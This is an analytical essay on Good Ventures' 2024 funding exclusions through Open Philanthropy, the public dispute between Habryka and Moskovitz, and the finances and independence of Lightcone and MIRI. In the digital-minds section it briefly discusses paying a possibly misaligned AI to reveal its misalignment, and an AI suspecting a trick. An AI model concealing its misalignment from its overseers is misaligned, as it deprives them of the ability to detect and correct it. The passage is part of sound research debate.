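At Good Ventures' 2023 level of giving through Open Philanthropy, 5 per cent would be about $29 million a year. That is a small change for the foundation, but it could be most of the money in a small field. The percentage also covers only work that Good Ventures was already funding, not anything Open Philanthropy would have started later.

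Berger's main example was of this second kind. Open Philanthropy staff had wanted to explore research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. The announcement did not include a complete list of exclusions, and readers asked for one. Grantees, forum users and staff later supplied the rest.

| Kind of work | Evidence that Good Ventures excluded it | Berger's update of October 2025 |
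|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger confirmed it in the announcement | Open again |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy confirmed it in November 2024 | A wider range considered, case by case |
| Some work on macrostrategy (humanity's long-term prospects) and futurism | Berger implied it when he announced the update | A wider range considered, case by case |
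| Wild animals and invertebrates, including farmed shrimp and insects | Forum users and a grantee reported it; Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of work he was not convinced by | Not mentioned |
| Parts of the rationalist community, including Lightcone | Habryka reported it; Moskovitz said he no longer wanted to be responsible for "that community" | Not mentioned |
| Gene editing | One forum user reported it, without being sure how far it went | Not mentioned |

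Good Ventures had supported much of the recent work on invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Another grantmaker, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fund the insect work through 2026, but other projects in these areas had no secure funding. Someone at Rethink Priorities also thought the organisation had lost significant funding for digital sentience research because of the change, but called this estimate speculative.

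### How the decision bound Open Philanthropy's staff

Before 2024, Open Philanthropy's staff could usually assume that Good Ventures would fund whatever they recommended. After the announcement, they could no longer send the foundation proposals in the excluded areas, however good, and they had to apply a higher bar to any other grant that might use up the foundation's "limited bandwidth", meaning Moskovitz and Tuna's time and attention.

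The second constraint has no clear boundary. A programme officer can tell whether a project is about shrimp, but has to guess whether an AI policy group will embarrass the donors or require their attention. Berger acknowledged that programme staff would "face more constraints" and that Good Ventures had made this decision itself rather than leaving Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits.

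Habryka was confident that staff, if surveyed, would say they could no longer make a substantial share of their most valuable grants through Open Philanthropy. He offered to bet on the result. Someone who replied to him agreed that the share was "non-trivial" but said that whether it was "huge" was a matter of judgement. Nobody seems to have run the survey. Moskovitz thought the prediction was true for the moment, but only because staff had no other large donors to send the excluded proposals to.

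An anonymous commenter claimed that leaders had told staff "we are not doing XYZ anymore", without encouraging them to find another funder. Berger denied that this was the policy. He pointed out that his post had twice invited other donors to get in touch, and he planned to do much more to find such donors. The commenter accepted that Open Philanthropy was more open to involving other donors than they had thought, but said that former grantees had heard something different.

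One commenter knew of people who looked at how Open Philanthropy divided its money between causes and assumed they would reach the same division themselves. This inference was always doubtful, and it became more so once the donors had ruled out some work for reasons other than its value. Habryka later added that staff have to stay on good terms with the donors, so he expected the staff's estimates of a project's value to be least reliable where the donors have strong opinions.

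### Habryka's objections

Habryka's first complaint was that Good Ventures had described the change misleadingly. He thought it was more a blacklist of "specific methods, associations or conclusions" than a reduction in the number of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which was still one of the foundation's priorities, and by his account thousands of people in the field used what it built. He wanted Open Philanthropy to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk. He argued that if the rationalist community was as flawed as Moskovitz believed, the flaws would show up as a lack of impact.

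Moskovitz more or less conceded that the description was accurate. He had first tried to be more selective, taking "a scalpel to the problem", but found that his impressions when he approved a grant did not predict whether he would regret it. He concluded that he needed broad rules. Habryka thought the announcement should have made this clearer, but he did not accuse anyone of lying.

His second objection was that anyone who thinks carefully about a difficult subject for long enough will reach some unpopular conclusions, and that people in a field will think badly if they know which conclusions would lose them their funding. He would have judged researchers by their consistency, the accuracy of their predictions and their record of finding useful opportunities.

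Habryka's main example was digital minds. He said researchers had taken up the subject because of their views about how AI would develop, and that their findings could affect technical decisions about how to control AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt suggested, for example, that if an AI system has preferences, people might be able to pay it to reveal that it is misaligned. Wei Dai doubted this would work because the AI would suspect a trick, and people would probably find it easier to trick the AI than to make a genuine offer it could believe. Ozzie Gooen thought most questions about digital minds could wait until after AGI. Since researchers disagreed about how urgent the subject was, a funder could reasonably give it low priority, but Habryka complained that Good Ventures had excluded it for other reasons.

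Habryka also thought the policy would fail by its own standard and make the movement less attractive. He believed that unusual work had brought in donors such as Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. His examples were the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, LessWrong, Carlsmith's writing and research on whether insects suffer. Moskovitz had seen the movement become "less and less appealing to other funders" as it expanded into such areas, and he found it hard to believe that these donors had come because Open Philanthropy supported that work. Both men were relying on impressions, and both could be right, since work that attracts one donor may repel another.

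Other commenters questioned whether the exclusions would protect anyone's reputation. One noted that nearly all the bad press of the previous year had been about FTX, billionaire philanthropy and AI risk, and that Good Ventures was not leaving AI risk. Another said newspapers would keep calling Lighthaven an effective altruist venue regardless of who paid for it. Moskovitz accepted that the criticism would continue, but said he came from the "less is less" school of public relations.

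An animal welfare advocate argued that groups outside effective altruism were already running corporate campaigns for chickens when EA money arrived, but that projects such as stunning shrimp before slaughter existed only because EA donors had been willing to consider strange ideas. If that is right, cutting the strange areas removes much of what EA donors had added. A sceptic in the same thread replied that his well-educated friends found research on the welfare of future machines very odd, and that a hostile journalist could easily write about millions spent on "robot minds" while living people suffered.

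Habryka also thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world", though he expected almost every reader to disagree. He wrote that an organisation could get many things right and still do great harm because of a few mistakes. He believed Open Philanthropy could have done more to prevent FTX's collapse, or at least limit the damage. He also thought it had spent millions on growing the EA and AI safety communities while neglecting the institutions that help their members argue and coordinate. He compared this to a company that hires too fast, neglects to train the new staff and loses its culture.

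One reader said Habryka had shown only that the grants could have been better, not that they did harm. The reader was right about this exchange, because the exclusions affected a small part of the portfolio and cannot make the rest harmful. To show harm, Habryka would also have to show that more people and money have made the AI safety field worse, which depends largely on the arguments about OpenAI and Anthropic.

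### Lightspeed Grants

Habryka had a more personal grievance about the shortage of other donors. He had spent years on projects meant to bring more funders into the field, mainly the Survival and Flourishing Fund and later Lightspeed Grants, which he designed so that donors besides Tallinn could use it to distribute money. He blamed Open Philanthropy for much of the field's dependence on a single source because it had declined to fund these projects and discouraged him from working on them.

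By his account, in about the spring of 2023 he asked Open Philanthropy for money to develop and run Lightspeed, but not for money to pass on to others. After six months of delays, staff told him "out of the blue" that they would not fund any Lightcone project except LessWrong. They had not asked how much Lightspeed would cost, so he suspected they had never seriously considered it. He said this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed.

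A commenter found the complaint odd. Tallinn was already willing to give, so it seemed natural to the commenter that he would pay for his own grantmaking system, and Open Philanthropy would not make the field less dependent on itself by funding Lightspeed. Habryka admitted that leaving the cost to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision". He said he had been affected more by the discouragement he had picked up over the years in conversations with Open Philanthropy staff and people close to them.

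This is Habryka's side of a private negotiation, but the refusal is specific, and he described it in front of people who could have contradicted him. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have" dissuaded Habryka. He also accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time the community had lost in finding other donors.

The refusal came before the June 2024 announcement, so Good Ventures' exclusions did not cause Lightspeed to close. The exclusions ended Good Ventures' remaining support, which was for LessWrong itself, and Lightcone then had to raise all its money elsewhere.

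### Moskovitz's answers

Good Ventures had said that new causes used up its leaders' limited capacity. Habryka guessed that this was a euphemism. He suspected that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the excluded work, and that they had strong feelings about anything that might harm their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that caused them problems. Moskovitz replied that he thought all the work was valuable, at least in expectation. He called the second suspicion "basically right", but added that the problems affected the whole EA movement, not only him and his wife.

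He soon regretted this answer and withdrew it. Readers took him to be confessing that he cared about public relations, whereas he had meant to agree with the part about other costs. He kept returning to energy, attention, stress and political influence, all of which he considered scarcer than money. He gave two examples:

- He was anxious about retribution for his political work in the United States. He accepted this cost because he believed in the work.
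- He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced that it deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but there were more and more areas like it, and each took some of his energy. He wanted somebody who believed in the work to take charge of it.

This answers Habryka's charge of euphemism fairly well for insects, because Moskovitz described a limit on his patience for causes he doubted. It works less well for Lightcone, because a foundation that delegates nearly all its decisions should need very little of its owner's time to approve one more AI safety grant.

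Moskovitz spent time on such grants because he felt responsible for what grantees did with his money. His most concrete example involved Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney. In 2019 Moskovitz's foundation gave a group a grant for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. Many people in the city then blamed Moskovitz for backing Boudin, although Moskovitz had not even voted for him. A public clarification helped only a little.

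The Boudin story is about blame from other people, but some of what Moskovitz wrote was about his own conscience. He did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform where somebody he loathed was speaking. One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether he would fund something if nobody could ever trace the money to him. He probably would fund research on digital minds, which he considered valuable and hoped another donor would pay for, but probably not a platform used by people he despised. Concern for his reputation therefore does not fully explain why he withdrew from the rationalist community, though it explains some of the other exclusions better.

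Moskovitz's main objection to the rationalist community was to "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from who holds it and what else that person believes. He thought rationalists had turned this into a purity test, welcoming people with extreme opinions as long as those people were also right about something unpopular. Habryka replied that refusing to dismiss all of a person's ideas because of one offensive opinion is very different from welcoming that person, and that rationalists were selective about whom they came to respect.

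Some readers assumed that Moskovitz meant the speakers at Manifest, a conference associated with the forecasting site Manifold. One of these readers said Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an EA one, and found LessWrong no edgier than the EA Forum. Moskovitz answered that rationalists were the people who made room for such speakers, even in spaces that were not theirs. A later commenter, who admitted knowing little of the background, thought the real disagreement was about racism, and that people talked about reputation mainly to avoid an endless argument over what counts as racist. Moskovitz did not say this in the exchange, but it fits his remark about platforms better than a simple fear of bad publicity does.

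Habryka said he had found many people on LessWrong despicable, but that his job was to let readers form their own opinions. He argued that a working platform will nearly always host people its creators dislike, and that donors are also responsible when they let such institutions decay. Moskovitz replied that he had long accepted that he would not live up to Habryka's values and was trying "to get back into integrity" with his own.

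He also declined to explain individual exclusions. He expected critics to use any detail he gave to attack him again, and described the attitude in EA communities as "give an inch, fight a mile". He was partly right, since readers used his most open answer against him the most. But without explanations, applicants do not know where the boundaries lie and will tend to stay further from them than they need to.

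Moskovitz accepted, on Habryka's word, that his decisions were having a chilling effect. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. He stressed that many people at Open Philanthropy agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him, and that as far as he knew nobody had lost their job over the disagreement.

### Where the two agreed

Habryka and Moskovitz both wanted the field to have several large donors. Moskovitz said FTX's arrival had made this seem possible, but after it collapsed, the thought that "tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true. He wrote that his power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and he offered to leave its board or enlarge it. He also suggested that the rationalist community would be more coherent if it found funders who shared its norms.

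Moskovitz and Habryka even agreed about the merits of an endowment, a large one-off gift to an independent grantmaker. A commenter proposed one as a way for Good Ventures to support strange work without being blamed for it. Moskovitz had once suggested the same thing, but his team had told him it was naive to think critics would accept the grantmaker's independence as an excuse. Habryka agreed that critics would not accept it. But he thought an endowment would have made funding more diverse, and had argued for one for years. By June 2024 he believed it was too late. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea if it proved impossible to find other donors.

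Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about whether new donors should work through Open Philanthropy. Habryka thought its staff would keep worrying about Moskovitz's reputation even when advising someone else, so he recommended that any new donor with more than about $200 million hire some of them away into a separate organisation. Moskovitz doubted that this would protect him, because outsiders had treated him as a follower of Bankman-Fried even though FTX had its own foundation. Another participant thought Habryka was too pessimistic, noting that many think tanks begin with one funder and develop a separate reputation later.

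More donors might also make embarrassing grants more common. One participant, who liked the idea of several funders, recalled that FTX had quickly funded projects that looked bad and that this had damaged everyone associated with effective altruism. A dominant donor can restrain such spending. The participant doubted that the movement could have both a better reputation and a wider range of funders. Moskovitz replied that "PR risk" was too narrow a way to see the problem, but this did not really resolve the conflict between the two goals.

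Berger's organisation, Open Philanthropy, found other donors. In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, he wrote that its first serious attempt to support other funders had brought "a surprising degree of early success". This supports Moskovitz's hope that giving would become less concentrated, but does not show that the new donors wanted to fund the work Moskovitz had excluded.

### The 2025 podcast

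In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, Habryka explained how he thought the exclusions worked in practice. He dated the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024, when he believed Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation. His new point was that a project now had to be *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation, not just good and actually low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

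Suppose an officer has ten strong proposals. The donor would be happy with nine of them, but the officer can tell in advance for only six. If the officer could ask the donor about the other four, three more would get funded. Otherwise, the officer must either drop all four or risk the relationship for the sake of three. A cautious officer will drop them, and the donor will never find out that he would have liked most of them.

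Berger supported part of this account when he announced that staff would apply a higher bar to grants that might need the donors' attention. Moskovitz supported another part when he told Habryka that he could not get to know everybody in the community and did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgement either. Neither said how often staff could raise a difficult case with Moskovitz or how he responded, which is the most important part of Habryka's theory.

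The hosts warned that the episode was "pretty one sided" and that nobody involved, including Habryka, was happy about it. Open Philanthropy had declined their invitation to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

After the recording appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly denied that the change was about his reputation. Another thought he had confirmed the broad outline and disputed only particular misreadings. Both descriptions fit parts of what he wrote. But a listener who heard only that he "became more concerned about his reputation" would miss his points about conviction and responsibility, and would probably think worse of him than his words justify.

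Another LessWrong reader took Habryka to be saying that Open Philanthropy would make good grants if Good Ventures let it. Habryka replied that he thought Open Philanthropy's effect would still be bad without Good Ventures' constraints, though he was much less sure of that. He guessed that it would have been good for the world if Karnofsky had kept running it. Someone else had read through roughly four years of its grants and thought that almost all those likely to help with superintelligence came from before Karnofsky left. This is one person's classification, but if it is right, Open Philanthropy's leadership shares some of the blame with the donors.

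### Muehlhauser's clarifications

Habryka had also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", though he warned that he was speculating. When someone repeated the claim on the EA Forum, the only immediate reply from anyone in authority was "This is false". Habryka said that people at and close to Open Philanthropy had told him it was very reluctant to fund anything associated with the right, and that a flat denial did not help resolve the question.

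Readers looking for counterexamples found a Norwegian think tank, which Habryka dismissed because he had been talking about American politics. They also found grants to the Niskanen Center, which has libertarian roots, for work on immigration, and a 2021 grant to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had no long-standing objection to working with the right, but the 2021 grant, at least, was too early to test whether its policy had since changed. Habryka gave a language model the list of 2024 grants, and it found no clear examples. When another reader asked for a similar search for left-leaning grants, he admitted that the answer was not very good.

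Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance and policy, tried to correct several such beliefs in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). He wrote that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy declined a proposal were wrong, and that Good Ventures was among the most flexible of the AI funders it advised. Open Philanthropy also regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists about catastrophic risks. In the previous year it had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them, including some to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

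He called AI policy work aimed at conservatives "especially urgent and neglected", and said he regularly recommended it to "several funders". A commenter named Jason pointed out that he had not said whether Good Ventures was one of them. Jason did not think donors should have to fund work that conflicts with their values, but he argued that a funder this important to a field should say clearly what it will not support. People who care about an excluded area might then decide to earn money to donate instead of applying for grants they would not get.

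Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, might shift, and were very different from Habryka's description. He also thought they should make little difference to applicants, because millions of dollars from other donors were available for such work and his team had spent years looking for good projects. Habryka doubted this, as he thought Muehlhauser did not meet most of the people who could do the work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

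A shortage of good proposals is consistent with both views. If promising founders hear that the main donor avoids conservative projects, fewer will start one, and the advisers will see few proposals worth funding. Habryka had exaggerated the rule, but Jason's question revealed a real restriction that most readers of Muehlhauser's original post would have missed.

They also argued about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team, and cited a joint project with several funders. Habryka replied that the other donors were putting about $20 million a year into it, and that Open Philanthropy deserved perhaps half the credit. Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so it would take three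 projects of that size to reach 5 per cent.

Other donors provided 15 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, which would leave 85 per cent for Good Ventures. Habryka proposed giving Open Philanthropy only half the credit for other donors' money, which would raise Good Ventures' share to about 92 per cent. That is below his figure of 95 per cent but above the 90 per cent on which he had offered to bet. He had already agreed that the share could be much lower for AI policy alone.

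Muehlhauser also addressed the suspicion that grantees had to be polite. He thought the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and that their critics spoke up too rarely. Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about basic premises, and several of its grantees regularly criticised the companies. Open Philanthropy later gave examples, but had to withdraw some after a reader noticed that they came from journalists at a publication it had never funded. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy tolerated critics, but guessed that Good Ventures tolerated them much less and that criticising Moskovitz in public could count against an applicant. He gave no example of this happening.

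Some applicants have suspected that Open Philanthropy rejected them to protect its reputation. A person connected with Manifold, Manifest and Manifund wrote that none of the three had ever received Open Philanthropy funding. This person speculated that Manifest's choice of speakers had made them too risky, but thought that Open Philanthropy had at first simply found them hard to assess. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered without Open Philanthropy's records, and Muehlhauser's warning about guesses applies here.

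### The partial reversal and the position in 2026

On 1 October 2025, less than 16 months after the announcement, Berger said that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and "a couple other smaller areas", such as macrostrategy and futurism, case by case. He hoped to publish clearer limits later. He did not think the change was very large in practice, because Open Philanthropy now worked with more donors, and he encouraged people to send good proposals whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

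Berger gave no reasons for the reversal, so it is unclear whether the criticism had any effect. The areas that reopened were mostly those where Moskovitz had seen value but worried about the downsides of being the funder. Berger did not mention invertebrates, a cause Moskovitz had been unconvinced by, or Lightcone and the rationalist community, which Moskovitz had not wanted to be responsible for.

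By 2026 Moskovitz was also giving through Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Habryka said Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on. Lightcone Commons is presumably the "$35m/quarter project to reform grantmaking" that Habryka discusses with Wolf Tivy in *Oliver Habryka interview*.

The scheme has a similar purpose to Lightspeed Grants. It also fits what Moskovitz said he wanted in 2024, because other people now share the work of choosing and defending grants. His advisers include Habryka, whose community he had said he could not trust by default.

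## What the disputes show about independence

In June 2024, in the comments under Open Philanthropy's announcement of the funding exclusions, Habryka told Moskovitz that he was "causing pretty huge harm for the world". Two years later Moskovitz was helping to fund a grantmaking scheme that Habryka had set up. Public arguments are therefore a poor guide to whether the rationalist organisations are independent of effective altruism. Rationalist leaders criticise their funders openly, but their organisations may still depend on those funders, and the two sides may still belong to the same movement.

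### Four tests

Four questions help to separate these possibilities:

- Did the critic risk money by speaking? Criticism is better evidence of intellectual independence if the critic stood to lose a grant and had some reason to think the funder would take offence.
- Did the critic's work continue after the funding ended? This is the most direct evidence of financial independence, though an organisation that survives by finding one new patron has only changed which patron it depends on.
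- Did the two sides act on different strategies? People can argue for years and still spend their money in much the same way.
- Do they still share staff, forums and donors? If so, they are probably arguing inside one movement, however angry they are.

The table covers the main disputes. Its last column lists what happened next, which the criticism did not necessarily cause.

| Date | Critic | Funding tie at the time | What the critic could lose | What followed |
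|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Karnofsky, on the Singularity Institute | None | Little, since he was advising donors | Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016 |
| 2016–17 | Soares and colleagues, on the review of MIRI's research | One-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI | The likely renewal | $3.75 million over three years, then two more grants |
| December 2021 | Yudkowsky, on biological anchors | Two-year grant of $7.7 million to MIRI, in its last months | A further grant | No later award to MIRI on Open Philanthropy's grant pages |
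| 2022–24 | Yudkowsky and MIRI, on AI companies | The two-year term had run out by spring 2022 | A new grant | MIRI began to campaign for a halt, and held no fundraiser until 2025 |
| June 2024 | Habryka, on the funding exclusions | $2.96 million over two years to Lightcone, probably still running | The chance that Good Ventures would change its mind | Lightcone raised money elsewhere, but came close to shutting down |
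| December 2025 | Yudkowsky, on forecasts and grants | No current grant to MIRI that either side has announced | Gifts to the fundraiser MIRI was holding that month | Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026 |
| April 2026 | Bensinger and Habryka, on candour and Anthropic | MIRI probably already had Moskovitz's gift; Coefficient Giving was not recommending grants to Lightcone | Later gifts from Moskovitz or from Anthropic's staff | Moskovitz became an early funder of Lightcone Commons |

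Hoffman and Dai, who criticised the OpenAI grant in 2017, are not in the table because they wrote as individuals and their comments provide little evidence about any institution.

Everyone in the table had a reputation and an audience before the dispute began, so the table is decent evidence about MIRI and Lightcone but not about how free an ordinary grantee feels.

### What Yudkowsky and Habryka had to lose

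Yudkowsky criticised Open Philanthropy in 2021 while it was still funding MIRI. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a two-year grant in February 2020, and MIRI announced it that April. Yudkowsky's essay on biological anchors appeared in December 2021, when the grant had two to four months left, depending on whether it ran from the award or the announcement. MIRI had expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60 per cent of its budget that year.

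The risk was probably smaller than that percentage suggests. Open Philanthropy had already committed the money, so only a renewal was at stake. It had increased MIRI's funding during several years of open disagreement, and Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had commented on a draft of the essay. MIRI had other supporters too. It went six years without a fundraiser, and MIRI (2024) reported in an end-of-year update that it still had just over two years of reserves.

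Open Philanthropy may have made no later grant because MIRI's work changed, rather than as punishment. It had been paying for MIRI's technical research, which, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, was the institute's main focus only until about 2022. MIRI also may not have asked for more. In any case, MIRI carried on without the grants, which is evidence of financial independence in those years.

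Yudkowsky criticised Open Philanthropy again in December 2025, during MIRI's first fundraiser since 2019. He posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where MIRI was also appealing for donations. Moskovitz's gift arrived soon afterwards, so the criticism does not seem to have hurt MIRI much. This counts somewhat against Habryka's guess that criticising Moskovitz in public could hurt an applicant, although Yudkowsky had criticised Open Philanthropy's staff and EA institutions, not Moskovitz himself.

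Habryka was in a weaker position in 2024. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* (2023), Lightcone was to receive $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. A table of other grants in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* dates this support to October 2023. If that is right, the two-year term had more than a year left when Good Ventures announced its exclusions.

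The larger part comes to about $1.3 million a year. Support at the old level would have covered roughly three quarters of the $1.7 million or so in donations that Lightcone used in 2025 for LessWrong and its other projects apart from Lighthaven.

Good Ventures had already decided to stop funding Lightcone, so Habryka could not lose a renewal by speaking. Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, later explained that because of the donors' decision, the staff never settled whether they would have continued the funding. Habryka could still hope that Moskovitz would reconsider, and he asked him to. He wanted to be "evaluated on my impact on actual AI risk", and invited Moskovitz to do the evaluation himself if he had the time. But Habryka also said that Moskovitz's giving was harmful, which a grantee who only wanted the money back would be unlikely to say. His side of the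 exchange is therefore good evidence of intellectual independence.

The disputes are also evidence of financial dependence, because people seldom object at such length to losing money they do not need. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy's refusal to pay for anything but LessWrong was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants. By that account, Lightspeed Grants was not financially independent of Open Philanthropy.

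This inference has limits. Habryka also objected on behalf of researchers who might avoid certain conclusions to protect their grants, and he could have made that objection even if Lightcone had been rich. People also resent decisions they think unfair, whether or not they need the money. Lightcone's finances are better evidence. It had barely survived the loss of Good Ventures' support. In December 2025, Habryka wrote that it had less than a month's money in the bank, and that he expected to shut it down and start selling Lighthaven if it could not raise about $1.4 million.

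### Who pays for MIRI and Lightcone now

MIRI's largest recent donor is Moskovitz, whose $10 million is more than Open Philanthropy ever gave MIRI in a single grant. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, about 350 people gave $1.8 million during the December fundraiser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) matched $1.6 million of that. Moskovitz therefore supplied about 61 per cent of the $16.3 million total.

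MIRI could still cope with losing Moskovitz better than it could have coped with losing Open Philanthropy in 2020. It reported that all these gifts together roughly tripled its reserves. Ignoring spending in the meantime, that implies about $8 million before the gifts and $24 million after, or about $14 million without Moskovitz's gift. The fundraiser had missed its $6 million target, so MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. His gift spared it that work and made it more confident about hiring, but MIRI had not been about to close.

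Lightcone's support comes mainly from individual donors and the SFF, while clients who rent Lighthaven cover most of the venue's costs. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker inside the EA movement, also helped in 2025, but Habryka did not expect it to do so again under new leadership. Lightcone's donation page has shown $1,457,155 raised, slightly more than the minimum it needed to survive, towards a goal of $2 million. By mid-2026 Habryka said that Lightcone was finally stable enough to hire perhaps three people, but he did not say whose money had made this possible.

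Neither Lightcone's nor MIRI's latest fundraising post mentions a Coefficient Giving grant made since 2024. Habryka wrote in December 2025 that Coefficient still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to Lightcone. A commenter in *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* noted that Coefficient now lists only selected grants, so the absence of a published grant proves little by itself. MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name for the $10 million but did not say whether Good Ventures paid it or Coefficient recommended it. If Coefficient recommended it, its staff now think MIRI is worth a large grant, but if Moskovitz gave it privately, he may have bypassed them.

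Some of the replacement money clearly came through effective altruism. Moskovitz is the movement's largest donor, and the EA Infrastructure Fund is becoming part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It is less clear which community drew in Tallinn, the SFF's founding donor, or Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, whom Habryka lists among the people who have given to Lightcone or strongly recommended it. Even if Habryka is right that the field's stranger work attracted all three, both communities produced such work, so either could have drawn them in.

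Of MIRI's roughly 350 smaller donors, 195 were new, and they gave about $685,000, or 38 per cent of the smaller donors' total. Some of them may have discovered MIRI through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which would make them the donors most likely to have no link to effective altruism. The new donors together supplied only about 4 per cent of the $16.3 million.

Lightcone has also become more dependent on Tallinn. He and an associated fund provided $1.7 million towards a settlement with the estate of FTX. In return, Habryka expects Tallinn to pay only half of what the SFF recommends for Lightcone until the withheld half totals $1.29 million. This arrangement is generous, but it reduces Lightcone's income from its main institutional supporter.

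### Habryka's view of funders in 2026

Habryka now criticises nearly every large funder in the field, including the one that supports him. He set out his views in a conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund. Chen published the transcript with a warning that AI had edited it and sometimes distorted the speakers' meaning.

He praised the early GiveWell, where Karnofsky published his reasoning so donors could check it. He thought this helped persuade Moskovitz to trust the organisation with far more money. In his opinion, Coefficient has largely abandoned this approach, and now makes many grants to protect its donors' reputations or to put itself in a better position to direct future money. He also argued that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge. He thought Coefficient had avoided the worst of this while people such as Karnofsky and Carlsmith blogged about their own ideas,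 but that nobody there does so any more.

Habryka had similar doubts about Longview, which he thought relied on personal trust and chose grants that looked respectable. He suspected that effective altruists praise Longview to rich donors partly because they fear the money would otherwise never reach charity.

His criticism of the SFF carried more risk, because the SFF was still funding Lightcone. He called the SFF risk-averse and objected to a rule that, by his account, permanently bars anyone who tells a joke in which a fictional character advocates violence. He decided to build an alternative after the SFF stopped advocacy groups from getting its fast "speculation grants". About 25 organisations had expected this money, and he guessed that the decision delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding.

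This is the best recent example of Habryka risking income by speaking out, though he also had an interest in promoting Lightcone Commons, which he was about to launch. He named Moskovitz and the staff of AI companies as the kind of donors who might use it.

Anthropic's employees may soon matter more than any of these funders. In December 2025 Habryka guessed that they would be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, and acknowledged that Lightcone's "relatively adversarial stance" towards AI companies made it a poor fit to distribute their money. When he and Bensinger attacked Anthropic's leaders in April 2026, they risked the goodwill of people who might become the field's largest group of donors, though neither has yet had to choose between that money and their criticism.

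### Two movements or one

The best argument that the two sides are independent is that MIRI acts on a different strategy. Open Philanthropy bought influence inside OpenAI, while MIRI spends its money trying to persuade governments to stop OpenAI and its competitors. If MIRI only wanted to please a funder, continuing its technical research would have been safer, since Open Philanthropy had supported that work even when it doubted the results.

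Moskovitz's gift complicates this argument. A donor can back two opposed plans as separate bets, as Alexander recommends, without either grantee having to change its plan, so MIRI may think as independently as before. But the disagreement over strategy no longer divides two groups of donors, because Moskovitz has funded both approaches.

Lightcone differs much less from Open Philanthropy in strategy. Rose thought that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for his team's goals, which included bringing more people and knowledge into AI safety. Open Philanthropy twice surveyed people whose work it valued and found that LessWrong had influenced many of them. Lightcone lost its funding because the donors did not want to be associated with parts of its community, even though the staff who advised them had not turned against its work.

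Moskovitz's wish for separation is also evidence that the communities differ. He thought the rationalist community did not need to be "inextricably linked" to the rest of what Open Philanthropy and effective altruists do. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said he could not control which norms the EA community chose, but could control "whether I fuel it". But if the two had already been separate, he would not have needed to separate them, and he complained that rationalist norms had spread into spaces that were not the rationalists' own. His later gifts to MIRI and Lightcone Commons suggest that he wanted a narrower separation than his words in 2024 implied, or that he changed his mind.

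The case for a single movement begins with shared beliefs. Habryka told Moskovitz that they had "identified very similar crucial levers in the world". Many people outside both communities now believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, so sharing that belief is weak evidence of a single movement. A shared way of judging good works is more distinctive. In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone calculated that people had mentioned it in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey 6.8 times per million dollars of its budget, against 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. Habryka called this an abuse of the numbers and joked about "spreadsheet altruists", but he expected his donors to find such comparisons useful. An organisation outside effective altruism would have little reason to use its former funder's survey to show that it was better value than an EA careers service.

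The two sides also share people and places to an unusual degree. Habryka reported that about half of the SFF's recommenders usually have to recuse themselves when Lightcone applies, because they are friends with its staff. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, he criticised one of the movement's best-known figures and said he had himself worked "in EA for the last 8 years". Habryka and Moskovitz conducted much of their argument on the same forum, where each could expect the other's supporters to read it.

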